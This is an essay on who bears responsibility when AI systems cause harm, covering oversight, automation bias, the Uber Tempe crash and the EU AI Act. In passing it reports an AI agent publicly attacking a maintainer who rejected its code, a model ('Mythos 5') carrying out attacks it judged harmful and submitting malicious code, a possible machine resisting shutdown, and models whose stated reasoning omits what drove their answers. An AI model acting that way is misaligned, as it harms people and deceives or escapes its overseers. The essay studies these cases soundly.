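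Most of today's systems do not learn in this way. The weights of a hiring screener or a language model normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so the developer can test the same system that its customers will use. That weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a fixed system can still behave in ways its testers did not expect. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that later writers have worried less about learning than about opacity, complexity and unpredictability.

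Matthias also treats blame and liability together for most of the paper. Lack of control is a good reason not to blame a company, but a much weaker reason not to make it pay, since liability can exist without fault. He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap would require society to take on the big technology companies and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". The problem he describes there seems to be more a difficulty in holding responsible people to account than a shortage of them.

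### Weapons and the wish to punish

In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs enemy soldiers who have already surrendered, although nobody ordered it to. A pilot who did this would be a war criminal. But the weapon's programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commanding officer's orders determine what it attacks. Nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias had instead assumed that we would keep the machines and change our practices.

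John Danaher added in 2016 that people will still want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it. He called this mismatch a retribution gap and feared that people would fill it by finding a scapegoat. The experiments on blame described earlier give this fear some support. Participants readily blamed an AI that had hacked into bank accounts, and how much they blamed the user depended on details that probably should not have mattered.

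### Why non-human errors leave more gaps

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of the responsibility gap. On his definition, the gap exists when something that can act but cannot be responsible performs an action, no one else is fully responsible for the action, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

The last condition, that a person would have been blamed for the same error, is easy to overlook. If a machine misses a shadow on an X-ray that a careful radiologist could also have missed, there is no gap in blame, because nobody would have blamed the radiologist either. If it misses pneumonia that any doctor would have spotted, there is a gap, because we would have blamed a doctor for that error and no doctor made it. Non-human errors are the most likely to leave a gap, since a person who made one would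 usually be at fault. A machine that made only excusable human errors would leave few gaps, even if it erred often.

### Four gaps in a city chatbot

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. New York City's MyCity chatbot, set up to help people start and run businesses, shows how the gaps differ. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, it told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had programmed it to give these answers.

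A culpability gap exists if no one deserves blame for the bad advice. At first, an official could truthfully say that he had not foreseen an answer about rats and cheese. That excuse no longer held after March 2024, when journalists published a list of the chatbot's errors and the city left it running.

Moral accountability is people's duty to explain their reasons to one another, and there is a gap in accountability when relying on a machine leaves them unable to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain her own diagnosis to a patient. A café owner in New York whose waitress asked why he had taken her tips could only say that the city's chatbot had told him he was allowed to.

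The public accountability gap concerns what officials owe to citizens. If a clerk had given the same advice, the city council could have asked to see the guidance he was following. With a chatbot, a private supplier may make some of the important decisions, and its work is harder for the public to examine.

An active responsibility gap appears earlier, when the people who build or run a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it. Somebody should have asked the MyCity chatbot about tips and dismissals before it launched, and checked its answers with an employment lawyer. If each department assumed that another would do this, the gap existed before the chatbot gave any advice.

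Closing one of these gaps may do little for the others. Sacking an official would satisfy those who wanted someone to blame, but the café owner would learn nothing from it. The city could publish all its test records and still find no one culpable. These gaps can also arise without machine learning. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems to have caused it. Leila's rejection is partly an example of this, since it took an agency, a developer and a carrier to produce it.

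### Foreseeing the kind of error

The carrier could not have predicted that date formats would count against people. But anyone who buys a screener today can know that it will probably reject some applicants for something irrelevant. Suppose this happens to one applicant in 1,000, and the carrier gets 5,000 applications a year. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year without one is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. (Errors with a common cause come in clusters, so a year without any is more likely than this, but the years that have them will have more.) The carrier can be fairly sure that it will wrong somebody, though it can't predict whom or how.

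Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, arguing that statistics about how well most lifts perform do not guarantee against errors and so do not help settle who is responsible. But blame does not require foreseeing the particular victim. A man who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street is to blame for whoever he hits. Mainz and colleagues mention a drunk driver who may not have been able to control the car when it crashed but did control whether to drink. Similarly, the carrier had full control over whether to deploy a screener.

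This seems to me the best reply to Matthias, but it proves less than it appears to. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) objects that a traveller may know she could be mugged on holiday, yet she isn't responsible if it happens. The paper is right that knowing something may go wrong isn't enough to make someone responsible. But its example is a little unfair, because the traveller risks only herself and a mugger does the harm. A closer comparison is a council that opens a swimming pool, knowing that somebody may well drown there over several decades. If it has fenced the pool and hired enough lifeguards, we don't blame it for a drowning, because opening the pool was a reasonable risk.

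Foreseeing a kind of error supports blame only if the deployer was unreasonable to take the risk, for example by skipping an easy precaution or ignoring earlier failures. The risk seems reasonable in Matthias's example of a system that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm causes a patient real distress. But if everyone knew the system's limits and the alternative was no diagnosis, it is hard to see what the programmer did wrong.

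It also matters how broadly we describe the kind of error. "Something will go wrong" is true of every human activity, so that description would make everyone responsible for everything. A description is narrow enough if the deployer can tell from it what to do. Someone who knows that screeners may react to the look of a résumé can reformat a hundred résumés and see whether the scores change. If the carrier could have run this check in an afternoon and didn't, it was negligent, and the date-format error is one the check is meant to catch.

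A carrier that knows only that its screener will make unexpected errors cannot tell which tests to run, but it can take general precautions, such as starting with a few applicants, giving people a way to appeal, and being ready to switch the screener off. A carrier that took none of these precautions is at fault even if no test would have revealed this error. Surprise also becomes a weaker excuse as knowledge spreads. A hospital that bought a pneumonia detector before researchers had shown how such systems pick up on hospital equipment had a better excuse than one that buys an untested detector now.

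A careless carrier may be to blame for the harm its screener causes, or only for risking that harm. A second carrier might buy the same screener and skip the same checks, but happen to have only applicants who write their dates in figures. It would be just as careless, but nobody would be harmed. If people deserve blame only for what they control, the two carriers are equally to blame, and the first deserves no extra blame for what happened to Leila. Yet we usually blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, and they have not settled it. If blame does depend only on control, the reply to Matthias justifies blaming the carrier only for taking a risk. Leila could then reproach the carrier for exposing her to that risk, but her complaint would be the same as every other applicant's.

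A carrier that took every reasonable precaution does not bear even that blame. Matthias is closer to his critics than his conclusion suggests, because he concedes in another footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings. He denies only that the manufacturer is responsible for the particular failure.

A case from early 2026 shows how much can depend on the decision to deploy. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* recounts that the agent then researched him and published an article attacking him as prejudiced. The agent's operator later told Shambaugh, anonymously, that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. This is a poor excuse because it admits the operator's own fault. The operator probably didn't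 foresee that article, but had let an agent publish without checking what it wrote.

### The case that there is no gap

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, or that they matter. Himmelreich argued in 2019 that Sparrow wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander cannot control every movement of her soldiers either, but she can be responsible because she is in command. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Peter Königs questioned in 2022 whether it is clear when gaps occur, or why they would matter morally.

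Königs's doubt is the hardest to answer. If everyone took proper care, the harm was an accident, and we don't look for a culprit after every accident. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp defend a similar view, that some risk from machines is tolerable and nobody is to blame for harms within that limit. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than his colleagues is no less to blame when he does something wrong. That is true, but it assumes that someone did something wrong, which is still in question in the case of the careful carrier.

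Still, an accident involving a screener differs from a lightning strike because a company chose the screener, saves money by using it, and could stop using it. Even someone who accepts that nobody is to blame may think the company owes Leila more than a bystander does. It may owe her an explanation, an apology or a second look at her application, none of which requires the company to be at fault.

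There are therefore fewer real responsibility gaps than Matthias feared. A gap requires a careful developer, a careful deployer and a harm we would have blamed a person for causing. Many of the usual examples fail the first two conditions. An hour of questions could have exposed MyCity's bad advice, and Leila's case stops looking like a gap once someone asks where the training records came from.

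### Taking on responsibility

People can also volunteer to take responsibility when no one else clearly bears it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander should accept in advance the blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this scapegoating, since it assigns blame according to rank rather than conduct. It is difficult to see how accepting blame in advance could make a person guilty. If I promise to take the blame for my brother's burglary, I may go to prison for it, but he is still the person who committed it.

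Maximilian Kiener, who argued that the blameless lorry driver owes the parents an answer, proposed more modestly in 2022 that a person can make herself answerable for a harm by declaring that she is, though she cannot make herself guilty that way. He compared this to giving permission by consenting. She can do it before or after the harm. The head of the carrier could tell Leila that the rejection was wrong, find out what happened and accept her questions, even though he was not at fault.

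This would give Leila much of what she wants, but people who feel resentment would still have no one to direct it at. It also depends on somebody volunteering to answer, and a company might volunteer only when the questions are easy. Kiener's later claim that people who cause harm blamelessly already owe an answer would therefore protect Leila better, if it is right.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke go further and make the duty a condition of using the machine. They argue that we let people act freely because they can respect the same freedom in others and face blame if they don't. A machine can do neither, so it has no right of its own to act freely. Its user lends it her right and keeps the duties that come with it. This explains why she remains responsible for what the machine does. The account is harsher on a user who has every reason to trust the machine and may know far less about it than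 the company that sold it to her.

### Might a gap be a good thing?

Danaher has argued more recently that the gap, which everyone so far has treated as a problem, can be a relief. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody, as when a doctor has one ventilator for two patients. People who make such choices can carry the burden for years, and handing the choice to a machine may spare them that.

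Mainz and colleagues argue that responsibility gaps can have value even when no choice is tragic. They imagine a government deciding whether officials or an AI system should process claims for financial aid, where both would make the same number and kinds of errors. If officials do it, some claimants will lose money they are owed, and some officials will also have done wrong. Those officials may be punished or feel guilty, and Mainz and colleagues think that having done wrong makes a person's life worse even if nobody finds out. They ask the reader to imagine being the parent of Anna, who has been in a fight with Dora. One attacked and the other defended herself. Their injuries are the same and no one will ever know who attacked, but a parent would still hope that it was not Anna.

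I find the example persuasive, and they claim only that it gives us one reason to welcome a gap, which other reasons may outweigh. But that reason looks rather weak in the benefits office. An official who makes an honest mistake after taking care has little to be ashamed of, so the machine mainly spares officials who would have been careless or unkind, while the claimant loses the chance to confront anybody. Assuming that the machine makes the same kinds of errors as an official also leaves out what makes learned systems troubling. An official may refuse a claim because he misread the income figure. If the machine refuses it because of the font, the claimant will find the error harder to discover, and nobody in the office will think to look for it.

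### Could the machine be responsible?

If the screener could be responsible, there might be no responsibility gap. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind. They required an agent to interact with its surroundings, change its state without an outside prompt, and adapt the rules by which it does so. Matthias's lift would probably meet these requirements. They counted such an agent as a moral one if it could do good or evil, and held that people may censure it by repairing, disconnecting or deleting it. But they distinguished being the source of an evil from deserving blame for it, and claimed only that mindless machines can be the source. Censuring a machine without blaming it is close to what Smart called dispraise, and it doesn't give Leila anyone to resent.

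Christian List (2021) compared AI systems with companies and other organised groups. A company has no body or feelings of its own, yet we hold it responsible for what it does, sometimes in addition to the people in it. In his view, a company can be held responsible if it can make moral judgments, get the information it needs and control what it does. None of these conditions requires a biological body, so a sufficiently advanced machine could meet them too.

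The comparison is useful, but a machine lacks the feelings that people bring to a company's decisions. When a board decides that a policy is cruel, its members know what cruelty feels like, and some of them may be ashamed. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that this capacity to feel is essential to moral judgment. She compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but experience nothing. She says that something that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict it, and can treat values only as items on a list with numbers attached.

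Véliz's argument depends on how much experience moral understanding requires. People born unable to feel physical pain still learn that it is wrong to burn someone. But they have felt fear and grief, so their case shows only that physical pain is not necessary. Véliz can still hold that moral understanding requires some feeling. If she is right, better performance on moral questions will never be enough to make a model responsible, whereas on List's view it might be, provided the model's judgments govern what it does. Mythos 5, which often judged an attack harmful and then carried it out, would fail List's test as well as Véliz's.

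In November 2026 the neuroscientist Paul Verschure tried to replace this dispute with something that scientists can test. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, describes free will as a form of control that brains evolved for living among others whose intentions they cannot see. He divides it into six capacities and proposes that an agent needs all of them to be responsible. Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* explains them through someone who finds a wallet while hurrying to work:

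| Capacity | What the finder does |
|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the owner discovering the loss |
| Endogenous drive | Has needs of her own, such as getting to work on time |
| Leeway | Thinks of several things she could do |
| Normative self-governance | Works out what others expect, and keeps her hands off the money |
| Diachronic integrity | Stays true to commitments she made long ago |
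| Experiential ownership | Recognises the decision as hers |

Verschure argues that current AI systems meet none of the conditions for responsibility. Their goals come from a training signal or a prompt, not from needs. Their answers vary because of random sampling, which he regards as luck rather than a choice between alternatives. Developers impose norms on them, and remembering more text does not amount to keeping a commitment. He therefore presumes human failure when an AI system does harm, and warns that blaming the machine makes it a scapegoat.

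People also learn their norms from others, such as parents and teachers, so what matters is whether they can later question them. Verschure denies that current systems can revise norms as people do, but in his audit he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. It is also doubtful that responsibility requires drives of one's own, since we hold companies responsible even though they feel no hunger or fear. Verschure allows that institutions can have the six capacities collectively, so he could reply that they have drives through their members.

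His evidence from the AI security incidents of mid-2026 is mixed too. He reports that malicious uploads fell to zero once it was clear to the model that the scenario was real, and infers that the model was responding to the framing and had no norm of its own. But many people who shoot strangers in video games would never do it in the street, and we take that as a sign that they do have a norm. AISI's replays support his conclusion better, because telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not change how often it attacked.

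A companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026), proposes a test that starts by assuming a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. Researchers would then disturb the mechanism behind each of the six capacities and see whether the behaviour changes as the theory predicts. A system that merely talks as if it had weighed two options would fail. The full test needs access to a system's inner workings, which companies rarely give to outsiders, and without it the result may be undetermined. No system has yet been through the whole test, and the claim that all six capacities are necessary is still a hypothesis. The theory also does not address what an agent deserves or who should pay.

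A machine could have a functional kind of free will and still not be blameworthy. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes a 2025 study by Frank Martela, which argues that some agents built on language models, including one that plays the game *Minecraft*, have this kind of free will because they have goals, choices and control over their actions. A fox has all three, but a sensible farmer doesn't think it has wronged him by taking a hen.

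Building a machine that passed Verschure's test might be unwise. It would have needs of its own, and he concedes that it might resist being switched off. He proposes that the deployer fix certain limits, including an authorised stop, that the machine cannot unlearn. Matthias's later chapter, *From coder to creator* (2009), had suggested a less demanding approach, in which Bernd Stahl's concept of "quasi-responsibility" might help to handle the gap. This concept treats a computer as responsible for practical purposes without claiming that it is a person. But the practical purpose is usually to get somebody to explain, pay or change what they do, and a person or a company would still have to do most of that.

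Holding a machine responsible would not excuse anyone else. Two people can both be fully to blame for the same burglary. Verschure compares the problem to war crimes, where a court has to consider both the soldier who fired and the officers above him.

### Managers who have not decided

Many businesses now give work to AI agents without having agreed who is responsible for it. In October 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published a survey that asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a serious error. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter named the employee using the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

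Some disagreement is reasonable, because companies use agents differently. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, 48% of the managers let AI do the work but had a person approve the result, 35% used it only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act by itself with monitoring or spot checks. An employee who signs off every message is in a different position from one whose agent sends them overnight, though it is doubtful how much a sign-off proves. The survey also measured opinion, so it does not establish which quarter was right.

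The disagreement is worrying mainly because it discourages testing before an error occurs. If the employee expects the risk team to answer for the agent, and the risk team expects the manager to, none of them has much reason to test it. This is the active responsibility gap, and a company can close it by giving somebody the job of testing the agent, along with the time and authority to do it.

Both accidents that Entrepreneur describes began with a person's faulty instruction. At a large American retailer, an agent sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. At an electronics company, an agent listed a leading product at 85% off for three hours, and over 700 people ordered it. The examples come from an executive at a firm that sells employee-monitoring software, so she has an interest in telling them. Neither fits Matthias's argument very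 well, because people wrote the instructions and connected the agents to live customers or prices. It would be harder to assign responsibility for an error that could not be traced to an instruction. When Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the Wharton study, asks senior leaders who would answer for an agent's mistake, they most often reply that they have never thought about it.

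## Whether a human supervisor can carry the responsibility

Almost half the managers in the Wharton survey had a person approve the AI's work. Besides catching mistakes, this arrangement seems to settle who is responsible. If a recruiter at the parcel carrier signs every rejection the screener recommends, a person has rejected Leila, and she can ask that person why. But signing does little to make the recruiter responsible for an error they had no real chance of spotting.

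### What a supervisor needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively only if she can change what happens, knows enough to see a risk and avert it, controls her own actions, and intends to do the job properly. On its account, she is morally responsible if she meets the first three conditions. A company that gives someone the role without the power or knowledge it requires therefore has no effective safeguard and cannot fairly blame that person for the system's errors.

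In practice, the recruiter has to notice the error, understand enough to disagree with the screener, and have the time and authority to act. She also needs to know that her manager won't punish her for overriding the screener, and all of this is harder when the errors don't resemble human ones.

The recruiter will mostly look for the errors people make, because those are the ones she knows. She will read the difficult applications closely and skim the easy ones, but a learned system may fail on those. Some non-human errors are still obvious. An official who read the MyCity chatbot's advice about cheese would have stopped it, but nothing about Leila's rejection would strike the recruiter as odd.

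If the recruiter disagrees with a colleague about an application, she can ask him what he saw in it, but if she disagrees with a score of 0.43, she can't easily tell whether the screener has made a mistake or found something she missed. To find a mistake, she would have to change details of the application and run it again, which she can't do if she has only a minute for each one. It is also hard to blame her for deferring to the screener, because deferring to a system that is usually right is often sensible. Even if she does find a mistake, she may have the authority to reverse one rejection but not to suspend the screener, which would go on rejecting other people for the same reason.

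Overriding the screener also exposes her to criticism. If she lets through an applicant with a low score and he leaves after a month, her manager can see that she was wrong, but nobody will know if she confirms the rejection of someone who would have stayed. When the screener's error is a familiar human one, she can defend the override by naming the error, but with an error like the date format, she may have only a feeling that the score is too low.

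### Eighty errors with a signature

Suppose a health insurer uses a system to decide 100,000 claims a year, and one decision in 500 contains a harmful error. An employee reviews every decision and catches 60% of the 200 harmful errors. Her review spares 120 people, so it is worth having. But she approves the other 80 errors, and the insurer can tell those customers that a person checked their claims.

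Suppose also that half of the 200 errors are of a kind people make, and that she catches 90 of those but only 30 of the other 100. Then 70 of the 80 errors she approves are ones a competent person would almost never have made. Those 70 were the hardest for her to catch, but they will make her look grossly careless once somebody has worked out what went wrong.

The insurer could add a second reviewer. If he also caught 60% of the errors and his misses were independent of hers, 32 errors would get past both. But he has probably learned to look for the same things she does. If he too catches 90% of the human kind and 30% of the other kind, 50 errors get through, and 49 of them are of the other kind.

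Reviewers can also do damage. If the first reviewer wrongly reverses 1% of the 99,800 sound decisions, she adds 998 mistakes, though many may be minor. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. They worry more about arrangements that give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

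### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects experts too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 40 mammograms looked, using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

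In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small, but it suggests that training does not fully protect doctors from being misled by wrong advice.

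Both experiments had much higher error rates than a company would tolerate in a real system. Rarer errors may be harder to catch, because people get worse at detecting a machine's failures when it seldom fails. The insurance reviewer sees 499 sound decisions for every harmful one, so approving is nearly always right. Improving the system would reduce the harm but would probably make her worse at catching the errors that remain.

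Supervisors may also feel less involved when a system narrows their choices. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), people oversaw an AI system using support software that left them six, four, two or one possible intervention. When the software was wrong and this led to a crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash. But their judgments of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change, so they did not simply shift responsibility to either.

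### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, an American federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away:

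| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
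| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators often encountered them.

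A human driver might also have been unsure what he was seeing, and could easily have mistaken a woman pushing a bicycle for a cyclist. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes her as a cyclist in its account of the crash. But a human driver would not have forgotten where she had just been each time he changed his mind about what she was.

The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave Vasquez no warning during that second. If the braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision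 in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put it, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

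Even an attentive supervisor is in a worse position than a driver. A driver who sees someone in the road brakes, while a supervisor may first wait to see whether the car will brake by itself. At 45 mph, the car travels 66 feet during each second of waiting. Vasquez couldn't have seen the classifications changing from the driver's seat, so a car that had failed to identify what was in front of it would have looked just like one that was about to slow down.

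Uber had made her job harder. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed its operators but rarely watched the recordings. Even so, it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite having no background in safety management.

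The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing at that spot while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. In March 2019 the attorney for another Arizona county, who had taken the case to avoid a conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced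 her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame when the whole system fails, even though she had only limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology instead of the person. Elish discussed the Tempe crash before the NTSB finished its investigation and before prosecutors charged Vasquez.

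Her example of Air France Flight 447 fits the idea better. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the automation disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours watching automated systems. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. Its angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

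Vasquez had more control than those pilots. She had a clear view and a brake pedal, and she had put the phone within sight before setting off. Boredom is a poor excuse for watching television, even if it can explain a wandering mind. She was at fault, not merely a scapegoat.

But the operator's fault doesn't clear Uber. The company gave one person a monitoring job at which, in the NTSB's words, "humans are very poor". It knew that some operators used their phones, and it hardly checked. So it was careless about the kind of failure that occurred. That doesn't prove Uber committed a crime, but it is hard to see why the operator alone should bear moral blame.

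Other reviewers bear less responsibility than Vasquez. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who gets the blame for approving a triage category (a ranking of how urgently someone needs treatment) that he could not check. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a nurse who gets the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation.

The person nearest an accident doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Elish points out that by the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A dramatic accident with a visible operator is more likely to produce a moral crumple zone.

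### Whether reasons from the system would help

A reviewer would be in a better position if she could see the system's reasons. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that she often needs them to be responsible. They imagine a hiring manager, Herbert, whose company uses software to rank applicants. The software ranks April last because she is a Black woman. If Herbert sees only the ranking and follows it, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he didn't know he was doing that.

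Like Matthias, Baum and colleagues assume that responsibility requires knowledge. If the system gives its reasons, Herbert can compare them with his own and reject a bad one. Reasons also help when the reviewer and the system have different information. Suppose a system recommends a lower dose because a patient takes another drug, but the doctor knows that the patient stopped taking it last week. She can correct the recommendation only if she knows the reason for it.

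A supervisor can rely on a system's stated reasons only if they reflect how the system reached its decision. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and examined cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old and later ones may do better, but a reviewer can't assume that a sensible explanation is complete.

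A partial explanation can mislead the recruiter even if everything in it is true. Suppose the explanation from the carrier's screener included the gap in Leila's employment but left out the date format. The recruiter could test it by removing the gap and running the application again. Leila's probability would rise from 0.43 to 0.60, above the cutoff, which would seem to confirm the explanation. But correcting the date format alone would also have got Leila through, and the recruiter's test would not show that her score had been lowered for such a bad reason.

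An explanation like this can be worse than none, because it gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking. If she reasonably trusts it, some of the blame for the rejection shifts from her to the company that gave it to her without testing it.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that regulators should rely on records made while an AI agent was working, not on the agent's later account of itself. The Tempe investigation shows that records can check a person's account too. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't. However, records mostly help people who investigate afterwards, since a recruiter with a minute for each application can't do much with a long log of numbers.

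### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

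These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues ask for, but the Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. It also requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. That is sensible, but the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second person helps less if both tend to miss the same errors, as in the insurer's case.

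Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to hiring screeners from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Overseeing an agent in advance

Approving each decision becomes impractical when an AI agent takes dozens of small steps an hour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a research leader whose agent sorts her messages, writes routine replies and declines unimportant requests. If she approved every message, she would lose most of the benefit. If she only checked overall patterns occasionally, she might learn too late that the agent had revealed a colleague's unpublished results.

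They propose that the supervisor do much of her supervising before the agent starts. She would write down rules, values and limits for it, along with the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. She would still supervise the agent while it works, and afterwards she would inspect the records and revise her instructions.

They also argue that she must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Kiener, a co-author, made a similar point about the blameless lorry driver. Holding her answerable gives people harmed by the agent someone to question without making her guilty of every mistake.

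Non-human errors are a difficulty for this proposal because a supervisor can't write a rule against a mistake she has never imagined. But she can limit what the agent may do without knowing why it might go wrong. The American retailer whose agent sent thousands of false messages could have required approval after the first 100. That limit would have worked whatever the cause of the messages. It would have to be built into the software around the agent, though, because an agent may break a rule that it can state, as Mythos 5 did.

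### When supervision does preserve responsibility

An agent submitted malicious code during AISI's test, and the project's human reviewer refused it. He could read the code and had the authority to reject it, so it would have been fair to blame him if he had approved it without reading it.

A company can give its own reviewers a similar chance. The carrier could have its recruiter judge some applications before she sees the screener's scores, so that the scores can't influence her. It could also plant errors among the scores to measure how many she catches, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The planted errors should include some that people wouldn't make, or the test will measure only how well she catches familiar ones.

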